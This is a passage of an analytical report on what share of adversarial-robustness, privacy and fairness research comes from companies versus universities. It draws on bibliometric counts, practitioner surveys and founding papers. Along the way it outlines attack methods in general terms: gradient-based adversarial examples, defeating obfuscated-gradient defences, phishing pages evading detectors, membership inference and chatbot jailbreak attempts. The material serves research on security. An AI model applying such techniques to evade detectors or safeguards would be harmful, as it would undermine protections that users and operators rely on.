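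Other counts from the same years vary more. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) collects several informal counts, in which company authors appear on 20% to 25% of ICML papers in 2017, 45% in 2018, and 22.2% of ICML and NeurIPS papers in 2019. The real share is unlikely to have doubled and then halved in two years. According to the paper, these studies rely on noisy data, so Hagendorff and Meding's 29% is the better guide to the period.

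#### Did companies get there first?

To find out which sector takes up new topics earlier, Hagendorff and Meding searched the papers for two words that were then in fashion, "adversarial" and "reinforcement" (as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards). Company papers scored 11.5 percentage points higher than academic ones (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 17.7), and mixed papers scored 7 points higher. From the curves for NeurIPS and ICML, they estimated that universities were about two years behind.

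This is much weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. "Adversarial" is also part of the name of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce realistic images by making two networks compete. GANs were very popular in those years, and Hagendorff and Meding acknowledge that the search term covers both subjects. The 11.5-point gap also combines "adversarial" with "reinforcement", so a company lead in reinforcement learning could account for a good part of it. Finally, the search included reference lists, so a paper on another subject would count if it cited a single GAN paper.

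There are only two founding papers, but the affiliations on them are better evidence that companies started early. Neither kind of evidence shows that companies kept a lead after thousands of other researchers joined the field.

#### Social impact

Hagendorff and Meding also searched for words related to the social effects of AI, including "privacy", "security", "AI safety" and parts of "fairness", "accountability" and "ethics". Academic papers used them more often than company papers, but only by 3.1 points (interval 0.2 to 6.0), and mixed papers used them about as often as academic ones. They concluded that academia has no ethical superiority over industry. The small gap seems surprising because companies' share of the fairness conferences was well below their share of AI research in general.

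The two results are compatible. Hagendorff and Meding compared how often the words turned up within each sector's papers, while Ahmed and colleagues counted how many papers at the fairness conferences came from each sector. A company's researchers can mention fairness in their NeurIPS papers as often as anybody else and still send almost nothing to FAccT. A word search also counts papers that barely touch on a topic, such as an image-recognition paper with one reference to work on privacy. At the general conferences, Ahmed and colleagues also found that the two sectors' topics were largely similar.

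If company and academic papers at these conferences use such words at nearly the same rate, companies' share of the papers that use them should be close to their share of all the papers, a little under 30%. "Security" is the word on the list that best fits robustness, so 30% is a reasonable guess for companies' share of robustness papers at these conferences, though it rests on a single loose search term and data that end in 2019.

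Companies fund some of the remaining papers. Hagendorff and Meding found a company's name in the acknowledgements of roughly 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers, with no clear trend over the five years. Only three of more than ten thousand papers included an explicit statement on conflicts of interest. NeurIPS began requiring funding disclosure in 2020.

### Attack and defence

In robustness research, attacking a model takes less computing power than defending it. To attack an image classifier, a researcher can take a trained model, compute how each pixel affects its answer, and change the picture accordingly. The best-known defence, adversarial training, repeats that attack throughout training and teaches the model to label the altered pictures correctly, so each round of training requires computation for the attack as well as for the learning. Companies have more computing power, so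 one would expect them to do relatively more of the defending and universities relatively more of the attacking.

There seems to be no count by sector that separates attack papers from defense papers, but attack papers are clearly more common. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on the subject from the four main academic security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 72% were about attacks. This emphasis on attacks suits universities, at least as far as computing power is concerned.

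Attack papers also often succeed in breaking defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-tested nine defences that ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Some of them worked mainly by spoiling the gradient, the calculation that shows which small change to the input will do the most damage. This made standard attacks fail even though the model was as easy to fool as before. Attacks designed to get around this problem succeeded against seven of the nine defences. A university group can overturn another group's results this way without training a large model, even if the other group trained one.

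An attack that needs little computing power can still take a lot of labour. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams managed all ten. The winners, a team of two, needed only 320 queries to the detectors but finished on the last of 42 days. The third-placed team was one person, who used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Papers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took less effort. The winners worked for the security company Kaspersky, but their attack depended on detailed knowledge of how web pages work, which a good doctoral student could acquire as easily as a company engineer.

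Companies do security work that never enters a count of papers. *Who Shares What?* (2024) compared 9,728 abstracts from four academic and six industry security conferences and found limited sharing of information between the two communities. It covers computer security in general, so it can't show how much of the industry material concerns machine learning. But if practitioners give a talk at Black Hat or DEF CON instead of writing for an academic conference, a count of papers would understate companies' share of the work.

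### Papers and practice

Companies that use machine learning have shown less interest in the field than the number of papers would suggest. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), an early study by Microsoft staff, reports interviews with the people responsible for machine learning and for security at 28 organisations. Nearly nine in ten organisations lacked the right tools to protect their systems. The introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, and the findings give it as 22 of 25 because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily.

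Five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. When the interviewers asked which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples, which most of the papers study. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive sectors such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, so a more typical sample would probably have been less prepared.

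*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasts more than 2,300 papers in six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson was also at Microsoft, and the survey is probably the same one, so this shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Two later surveys are independent of Microsoft. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, and 17.3% had seen somebody get around their AI systems. Most of their descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary crimes such as data theft. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of those five, both describing incidents with self-driving cars, doubted that it was deliberate.

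In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), the same group (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders can access in their systems, to learn whether the attackers in academic papers could exist. Only 4.1% reported enough access for attacks that require knowledge of the model itself, as the classic gradient attack does. The share rises to 34.6% for attacks that only require submitting inputs. Many papers assume that an attacker gets between 100 and 1,000 queries, but that range was rare in practice, where systems tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. All six kinds of attack in the survey were possible in some systems, though the conditions the papers assume were uncommon.

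Apruzzese and colleagues make the fullest case against the academic literature. Four of the six authors were at companies (two at Norton, one at Meta and one at Robust Intelligence) and two were at universities. Of the 88 conference papers they reviewed, 63% tested attacks or defences on images and 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems.

They then looked at what attackers do, using 9,174 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the team went through about half of the pages until they had found 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples. In 25 of the 100, the attackers had changed how the impersonated company's name looked, in 23 they had blurred its logo, and in 20 they had cropped the logo. None of these tricks requires any knowledge of the model. A search of the AI Incident Database,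 which held over 1,600 reports of failures, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Their third argument concerns the systems around the models. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content, in that order. The deep-learning models that researchers like to attack are mostly in the last layer. A spammer whose post disappears does not know which layer caught it, which makes it hard to carry out the trial and error that many papers assume. The head of AI at the security firm Sophos also said that companies have little economic reason to prioritise adversarial examples when so many ordinary attacks already get through.

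Academic researchers reply that they test against attackers with perfect knowledge because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out, and because stronger attackers may turn up later. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that this is the right approach for research. They also concede that their phishing evidence can't settle the matter, because they could only be sure whether a page came from a gradient calculation by asking the criminal who made it. Most researchers call a network robust if it correctly labels a certain share of altered test pictures. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) criticises this standard because it is unclear how it applies to systems in use.

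Newer evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, repeats the claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and adds no new cases.

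Most commercial systems are closed to outsiders, so university researchers experiment on public datasets and their own models. Apruzzese and colleagues don't expect companies to release their systems, but they suggest smaller steps, such as programmes that reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, staff to answer researchers' requests, and published outlines of how a system fits together.

### The move to language models

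Since about 2023 many researchers in the field have moved from image classifiers to large language models. A typical attack now tries to make a chatbot give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando and colleagues argued that this move has made the field's problems less clearly defined and even harder to solve and evaluate.

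Defences are harder to test on chatbots than on image classifiers. A researcher who alters a photograph can limit the size of the change in advance and then check whether the label is wrong. Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, and whether the reply is harmful is often a matter of judgement. Even in image research, where conditions are simpler, seven of nine accepted defences failed a careful re-test.

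There is no sector count for this newer work either, and the older sources cover it poorly. The Waseda list ranks new papers by their resemblance to old ones, so it will tend to miss papers on chatbots. Its highest-ranked entries for August 2026 include papers on long-standing subjects, such as attacks that transfer between models and how cars read traffic signs. Grosse and colleagues left out people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so their finding that outsiders rarely have much access is about an earlier generation of systems, whereas anyone with an account can send text to a public chatbot within its usage limits.

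This makes attack research easier for universities, which no longer have to guess how a closed product behaves. Kakkad and colleagues, who all work at universities, built one of their teaching exercises around corrupting the data that a chatbot learns from. A university team can also show that a commercial chatbot fails, but only the company can retrain it to defend it, and the company may change the model before anyone repeats the experiment. If researchers at frontier developers have an advantage in this part of the field, it is probably largest in work on defences for the newest models, and the older counts contain almost none of that work.

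## How much privacy research do companies publish?

About a third of papers on federated learning, a way of training a model without collecting everyone's data in one place, have a company author, roughly the same share as for AI papers in general. Published counts by sector seem to exist only for this part of privacy research, and not for differential privacy, attacks that recover training data, or papers at the field's own conference, the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS). Company researchers led three of the four papers that founded the field's main strands, but in federated learning, at least, universities took part in almost all later work.

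### Differential privacy

Publishing only statistics about a group does not always protect the people in it. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, then at a research laboratory of the electronics company NEC, proved that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough questions about a database can rebuild most of it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, introduced differential privacy, which limits how much the answers can depend on any one person's data. Dwork and McSherry worked at Microsoft Research, Nissim at Ben-Gurion University and Smith at the Weizmann Institute, so a count that divides each paper equally among its authors credits companies with half of this one.

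The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 5 the limit is 148 times, which is little protection.

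An old survey method meets the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth on heads. On tails, the person flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A cheat says yes 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer 25% of the time. A yes is three times as likely from a cheat, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from a single answer whether that person cheated, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who did. The expected share of yes answers is 25% plus half the true share of cheats, so if 40% say yes, about 30% have cheated.

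The standard error of that estimate is about 3 percentage points, and stronger privacy would increase it. At ε = 0.1, people would give the true answer only 52.5% of the time, and the error would rise to about 32 points, which makes the survey useless. With a million respondents, the error at ε = 0.1 would drop to one point, so methods in which each person adds their own noise suit organisations with a great many users. If a trusted organisation holds the raw data, it can add noise once, to the total. At ε = 0.1, a published count would then be off by about ten people on average, whatever the size of the dataset.

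### Training a model privately

A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each reducing its error on a batch of examples. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi and colleagues capped the influence of each example on an adjustment, added random noise to the sum, and tracked the total ε. The cap is necessary because the noise has to be large enough to hide the most influential example in the batch. Six of the seven authors were at Google, and the seventh, Ian Goodfellow, did the work there before moving to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

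The basic idea came from universities, where Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate published a noisy version of the same training procedure for simpler models in 2013. The Google team later made it practical for deep networks, mainly by adding up the privacy loss more precisely.

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns the updated model but not the data. The server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more data, and starts the next round. If a phone with 300 examples returns 0.2 for some parameter and a phone with 100 examples returns 0.6, the new shared value is 0.3.

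*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan and colleagues, 2017) described this procedure, and all five authors were at Google. This work too had a university precursor, a 2015 scheme by Shokri and Shmatikov in which participants shared a selection of their updates. Federated learning does not guarantee privacy by itself, because the updates contain information about the data. *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that reconstructed high-resolution images from updates alone. Engineers can add differential privacy to the updates to prevent this.

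### Testing what a model reveals

The fourth strand began in academia. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Shokri, Stronati, Song and Shmatikov tested whether someone who can only query a model can work out if a particular person's record was in its training data. They trained imitation models on their own data, then trained a classifier on those models' outputs to tell whether a record had been in the training set. The attack worked on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Shokri, Song and Shmatikov were at Cornell, and Stronati was at Inria, France's national research institute for computing.

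*The Secret Sharer* (2019), by Carlini, Liu, Erlingsson, Kos and Song, measured whether a language model memorises rare sequences such as card numbers. Two of the authors were at Google, two at Berkeley and one at the National University of Singapore. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), the team worked with Google to test Smart Compose, which suggests the next words of an email. Memorisation began early in training. Differential privacy prevented the extraction of secrets in every case but introduced meaningful error.

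| Strand | Founding paper | Company authors | First author's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Dwork and colleagues, 2006 | 2 of 4 | Microsoft |
| Private training | Abadi and colleagues, 2016 | 6 of 7 | Google |
| Federated learning | McMahan and colleagues, 2017 | 5 of 5 | Google |
| Tests of training-data leaks | Shokri and colleagues, 2017 | 0 of 4 | Cornell |

Companies led three of the four papers in the table, but this depends on which papers count as founding. Crediting the earlier university work on private training and federated learning would leave companies with only half the credit for differential privacy. The argument for choosing the Google papers is that later researchers built on them. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), who argue in *Position* that privacy research neglects important risks, started their survey in 2016 partly because Abadi and colleagues published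 that year. Companies seem to have turned private training and federated learning into large research topics, whoever had the ideas first.

### Counts for federated learning

Two reviews of federated learning sorted their papers by sector. Liu and colleagues covered 147 papers, including preprints, from 2016 to March 2020. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Solans and colleagues, 2024) covered 235 papers on a narrower problem, training a shared model when participants have very different data. The last row of the table gives Maganur and Kejriwal's corrected figures for AI preprints in 2025.

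| Papers | Academic only | Both | Company only | Any company author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 on federated learning, 2016 to March 2020 | 68% | 21% | 11% | 32% |
| 235 on uneven data in federated learning, to 2024 | 65% | 31% | 4% | 35% |
| 44,832 AI preprints, 2025 | 64% | 28% | 9% | 36% |

On this evidence, federated learning looks like an ordinary part of AI research. The difference between 32% and 35% is well within sampling error for reviews of this size. The drop in company-only papers, from 11% to 4%, is larger than chance would usually produce, but the two reviews cover different topics. If the drop is real, companies kept taking part but worked without universities less often.

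Both samples are selective. Jimenez and colleagues started with 5,489 papers and kept those published in highly ranked conferences and journals, then added a few dozen preprints that had enough citations or an author at one of the world's top 100 engineering universities. The university rule can only add papers with an academic author. The citation rule probably favors companies, whose papers get cited more.

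The full literature is far larger than the set of preprints in the table, and companies probably write a smaller share of it. *Evolving Topics in Federated Learning* (2024) counted 13,137 computer-science papers, with the most, about 380, in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal*. *Federated Learning for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) found 1,185 records on drones alone, although 445 of them matched only a broader search term that brought in many irrelevant papers. China had the most credits both among those 445 and among the rest. Companies' share of this literature may be closer to the 11.5% they have in Stanford HAI's count of AI publications worldwide than to their share of the preprints in the table.

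*A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Machine Learning* (Lo et al., 2020) covers studies up to January 2020. Google had the most papers (21), nearly twice as many as IBM (11), which came second. The Chinese online bank WeBank and Nanyang Technological University tied for third with eight each. The three companies in the top ten had 40 paper credits in total, and the seven academic institutions had 38. In adversarial robustness, by contrast, the ten organisations with the most articles were all academic.

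Google's lead in citations was even larger. Its 21 papers had 2,269 citations, more than twice as many as the other nine organisations in the citation top ten combined, but made up only about 9% of the studies Lo and colleagues reviewed. Within three years of the paper by McMahan and colleagues, Google was writing a small part of a literature that still relied heavily on its work.

### PETS and the security conferences

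A count for PETS would be easy to make, because the organisers' lists of accepted papers for PETS (2024) and PETS (2025) give every author's affiliation. The 2024 list includes a study of tools that deal with cookie banners. One of its authors works at both a research institute and secunet, a German security company, so how much of the study counts as company research depends on the counting rule. The count would also cover much more than machine learning, since the lists include papers on how websites ask for personal details and on identifying people from the sensors in virtual-reality headsets.

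Many important privacy papers appear at security conferences, but nobody seems to have counted these papers by sector either. *Who Shares What?* provides a public dataset that could help, with abstracts and affiliations for 4,089 talks at the four leading academic security conferences. A count based on it would still miss work that companies present only at industry conferences.

Searching for "privacy-enhancing technologies" may also undercount company papers, because practitioners may use other names for the same methods. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) compare what academics and practitioners understand by the term in *Do We Call Them That?*. They write that these methods have attracted attention "particularly in academia" and that their true success also depends on adoption by industry.

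### Where privacy papers appear

The newest large count that includes privacy is *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which covers 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at seven machine learning and language conferences and at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. A language model classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or none of these, based on its title and abstract. A second pass confirmed 4,226 ethics papers and gave each a main topic.

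Privacy was the main topic of 949 of the confirmed ethics papers, or 22%, and its share stayed near that level throughout. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES were spread across subjects such as governance, participation and accountability. Confirmed ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. At a steady 22%, that would be about 70 privacy papers in 2020 and 270 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so privacy grew only from about 1.0% to 1.3% of all papers.

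The labels seem reliable enough for these purposes. Silva and Oduro had a second language model label a sample of the papers, and it agreed with the first on the topic group for 85% of them. Their definitions matter more, because they count methods for private training as ethics but attacks that extract data from large language models as safety, so the GPT-2 study by Carlini and colleagues would not be a privacy paper. They also leave out PETS, the security conferences, journals and workshops.

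Silva and Oduro collected titles and abstracts but no affiliations, so their study doesn't show what share of privacy papers came from companies. It does suggest that the figure for general AI conferences, where companies appear on about a third of papers, is a better guide than the figure for specialist conferences, where they appear on only a fifth. If privacy papers at NeurIPS and ICML resemble the other papers there, the company share is probably nearer a third than a fifth at those conferences. That would agree with the federated-learning reviews and with the finding by Ahmed and colleagues that both sectors write about privacy. This estimate is inferred from venues, though, and an actual count could overturn it.

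### Deployment

The US Census Bureau made the first well-known use of differential privacy in 2008, when it released OnTheMap, an online map of where Americans live and work. Researchers at Cornell had designed the variant it used. The Bureau later used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and chose a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts. This allows one person's record to change the odds of a result by a factor of more than 300 million, although the protection of any single table is stronger because the Bureau divided the total among many tables. Critics, including some at the University of Minnesota, argued that the added noise would damage social research.

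Google began using differential privacy in its Chrome browser in 2014, with a system called RAPPOR. Each browser randomises its report on settings such as the home page before sending it, much as in the coin-flip survey. Two of the RAPPOR paper's three authors were at Google, and the third, Aleksandra Korolova, was at the University of Southern California.

Apple followed in 2016 with a similar system for learning which emoji and new words people type. Korolova and four other university researchers reverse-engineered the Mac version and published their findings in 2017. Each item a Mac sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total ε of up to 16 per day. Apple described its method the same year in its own online journal, under a team name rather than individual authors' names. A count based on conference papers would include the university criticism but miss Apple's account.

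Google was also the first to put federated learning into practice, according to Liu and colleagues, using it to predict the next word on phone keyboards. Lo and colleagues found only a few applications in regular use by 2020, and 183 of the studies they classified tested ideas that nobody had yet put into practice. Handwritten character recognition, a standard laboratory exercise, appeared as an application 109 times, and keyboard suggestions appeared 21 times. *SoK* (2023), a review of applied federated learning, found only 74 papers, the first from 2018, and about nine were case studies.

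There is little evidence that deployment moved publication towards companies. In federated learning, the share of papers with a company author was about the same in a sample ending in 2020 as in one from 2024. This doesn't show that deployment had no effect, because Google had deployed the method before the first sample ended, and nobody knows what the share would have been without deployment. Still, most of the literature doesn't require a deployed system. Jimenez and colleagues note that few public datasets come from real federated systems, so researchers usually divide a standard dataset among simulated participants.

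### Language models

Mireshghallah and Li looked at what privacy researchers have studied since 2016. They used a language model to pick out AI privacy papers from three security, three machine-learning and two language-processing conferences, and it found 1,322. In a hand check of 50 papers from each of the three fields, the model was right about all the security and language-processing papers and 48 of the machine-learning papers.

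Of these papers, 48.4% are about training-data leaks and 43.6% are about keeping users' data away from a central provider, including through federated learning. Both groups continue lines of work that began in 2016 and 2017. Only 2.0% of the papers, about 26, cover leaks through the documents, tools and AI agents connected to a model, and about three cover models that search the web and assemble scattered facts about a person. The neglected topics, including the use of models to guess private facts from ordinary text, make up 4.4% of the privacy papers at machine-learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language conferences.

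Mireshghallah and Li, of Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern, think the field has its priorities wrong. They found that by September 2025 the major providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, used consumers' conversations for training unless users opted out. Nearly half of the research aims to avoid this kind of central collection. The methods could help in principle, but Mireshghallah and Li say they often make a service slower or less useful, sometimes prohibitively so. The classification counts each paper's topic and does not assess its quality. A large literature on training-data leaks may also be justified if models keep memorising personal information.

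There seems to be no count by sector of papers on language model privacy, but universities and companies both work on the subject. In 2024, a team at ETH Zurich showed that language models can infer people's location, occupation and other attributes from ordinary online comments. The study required access to existing models but not the ability to train one. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy, at an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of text. Google said it performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

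## Why did universities keep most of the papers in these fields?

Universities write most of the papers in almost every part of AI, so their lead in these three fields isn't unusual in itself. Companies' share of privacy and adversarial robustness papers seems close to their share of AI papers in general. In fairness, companies appear on only about a fifth of the papers at specialist conferences, well below their share at general ones. An explanation might account for universities' general lead, the extra gap in fairness, or both.

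Six explanations seem plausible, and each makes different predictions.

| Explanation | Field with the lowest company share | Within a field | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments were cheap | The cheapest field | Companies write more of the costly work | Company share rises as experiments get more expensive |
| Problems had exact public definitions | The most exactly defined field | Companies write more of the vaguely defined work | Company share rises if the problems get vaguer |
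| Critics need independence from the maker | The field that criticises products most | Companies write few audits | Little change |
| Other university departments joined in | The field with the most law and social science | Companies write little on law and society | Company share falls as more departments join |
| Companies had little to gain | The field least useful for products | Companies write more on topics close to products | Company share rises if customers or regulators start to care |
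| University output grew faster | The field that grew most where few researchers work for companies | No difference | Company papers increase but their share stays flat or falls |

### Cheap experiments

Companies have far more computing power than universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that teams with a company author at NeurIPS 2021 reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Academic laboratories built around 65% of the largest models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. If computing power decides who publishes, universities should have kept the largest share in the fields that need the least of it.

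The team tested a version of this idea on about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest machine learning topics. A 10% rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in a topic's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, reports that companies' share of deep-learning papers at ten leading AI conferences rose more sharply after 2012, apparently because of the largest technology firms.

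The effect on publication is small, though. Over the decade, the words became 17.8% more common in academic abstracts and 33% more common in company abstracts. At a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share for every 10% increase in the words' frequency, that implies a total fall of only about 3% to 6%. Some of the association may also exist because the words spread faster in company abstracts, so a topic that attracts more company papers will contain more of them.

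Universities produced most of the recent conference papers even on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other systems build on, though these should be an especially hard subject for them. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected about 6,500 papers on these models, nearly all accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and credited each to its senior author's employer. Universities had 4,851 (74%) and companies 1,425 (22%). The typical accepted paper used four GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI.

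*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs are enough for most of the work because only 13% of the papers in the sample by Hao and colleagues were about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and these papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Papers on security, a category that includes adversarial robustness and privacy, used fewer than average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The GPU data are incomplete, since only about one paper in six gave a number. When the team surveyed first authors, 46% of those with both a published figure and a survey figure said they had used more GPUs than they had published.

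University researchers can avoid the cost of pre-training because some companies release their models. The papers in this sample most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. Besiroglu and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

More computing power may still help a paper get noticed. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more of it tended to produce more highly cited work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, reached a more sceptical conclusion.

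Low costs therefore help explain why universities can still write most AI papers, but they don't explain the gap in fairness well, because cheap experiments are cheap for companies too. Simulated federated-learning experiments cost little, for example, yet companies appear on as large a share of those papers as of other AI papers. The prediction about time also fails for recent years. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, according to Allen and Taufer, but the company share of AI preprints was about the same in 2025 as in 2021. The prediction about cheap and costly work within robustness or privacy is untested, because nobody has compared the company share of each.

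### Exact definitions and shared benchmarks

A researcher who has an exact definition and a public dataset can make progress on a problem without access to a company's product. Differential privacy has such a definition, and robustness has a standard test on altered images. Fairness has mathematical definitions too, but they often conflict, so a researcher who reduces one kind of unfairness may have to accept another.

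If exact definitions favoured universities, companies should have their largest share of papers in fairness, but they have their smallest share there. Within responsible AI, companies also preferred the technical questions, which contradicts the prediction. Clear definitions probably attract researchers in both sectors.

Shared tools might still help universities more, since companies need them less. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) examined 1,747 responsible-AI papers published between 2015 and 2022 and found public code for 47% of the fairness papers and 53% of the privacy papers. These figures are too high for the fields as a whole, because the team deliberately added papers with public code to its sample.

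Universities share code more often than companies do. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models and found that 81% of the papers written by academics alone came with code. Using a statistical model, they estimated the figure for company-only papers at about 49%. But this difference could as easily be a result of university dominance as a cause of it. Exact definitions may well explain why robustness research grew to some 33,000 articles in six years, but there is no good evidence that they gave universities an advantage over companies.

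### Independence from the maker

A company's staff may be unable to publish damaging findings about its products, but outsiders can. This could explain why universities do more of the work of finding fault with commercial systems.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a particular system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable. A team inside the company can carry one out if it is separate enough from the people who built the system. Internal auditors have a contract with the company they test. External auditors have no such contract and choose their own targets and methods, but they often struggle to get the information they need, and the company may retaliate. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) discusses the legal obstacles to audits that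 the system's makers did not commission.

Gender Shades is the best-known example of an outside audit. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, submitted them to face-analysis programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and compared the results with their own labels. They needed no access to the models themselves and very little computing power. All three companies later released new versions that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. But Gebru worked for Microsoft, so by the definition above the study was an external audit of only the other two companies.

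Gebru's later career is better evidence that independence matters. While working at Google, she co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models. Google reportedly dismissed her over it, although the company described her departure as a resignation. FAccT published the paper in 2021, after she had left. Besiroglu and colleagues cite the case as a reason to think that academics, perhaps especially tenured professors, are best placed to criticise such models.

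But audits are too rare to explain much of the gap in fairness. Birhane and colleagues found 341 papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, and 95 of them were among the 766 papers that FAccT and AIES published in those years. Even if none of the 95 had a company author, leaving them out would raise the company share at the three specialist conferences only from 19% to about 21%. Leaving out all 85 EAAMO papers as well, and assuming that none of those had a company author either, would raise it only to 24%, still well below the share at general conferences.

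The assumption is also false, because people at technology companies helped write some of these audit papers. Company researchers might still avoid writing other critical papers for fear of their employer's reaction, and a count of audits would not show this. In privacy, university teams tested Google's, Amazon's and Apple's systems from outside, but the team that extracted training data from GPT-2 included company researchers. The evidence for the independence explanation therefore comes mainly from fairness research, and even there it consists of individual examples.

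### Researchers from other departments

Companies hire many computer scientists but few legal scholars, philosophers or sociologists. A field that attracts the other three groups therefore gains university papers that no company team would have written. *SoK: Scope and Mission of CS&Law* (2025) describes how conferences that join computing to other disciplines have grown in number and standing. FAccT is among the most successful of these.

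In the FAccT survey by Laufer and colleagues, 75% of respondents said they had expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts. Some had both. Septiandri and colleagues found that responsible-AI papers tend to cite unusual combinations of sources, such as machine learning together with research on how people use computers.

This mix of disciplines could be enough to explain the gap in fairness. Suppose that the 61% of people without a background in the humanities, social sciences or arts wrote 61% of the papers, and that companies had an author on a third of those papers and none of the others. Companies would then have an author on about 20% of all the papers, which matches the counts. The calculation is only suggestive, because few people answered the survey and it counted people rather than papers. It also leaves out the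 social research that companies do take part in, such as the interview studies of responsible AI in industry, about a fifth of which have a company author.

The topics also fit the explanation. The two sectors wrote about different subjects at the specialist conferences but similar ones at general AI conferences, where nearly everyone is a computer scientist. However, machine learning and mathematical fairness dominated FAccT's papers despite the mix of disciplines there, which fits the explanation less well.

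The explanation doesn't apply to robustness or privacy. Security departments brought new researchers into both fields, but companies employ security researchers too, including the Kaspersky team that won the phishing contest. Federated learning is mostly computer science, and companies publish an ordinary share of its papers.

### Little to gain from publishing

A company might leave a field to universities because the research doesn't help it sell anything. One way to check is to look at patents, which list the earlier work they draw on. If companies use fairness or privacy research in their products, their patents should cite it.

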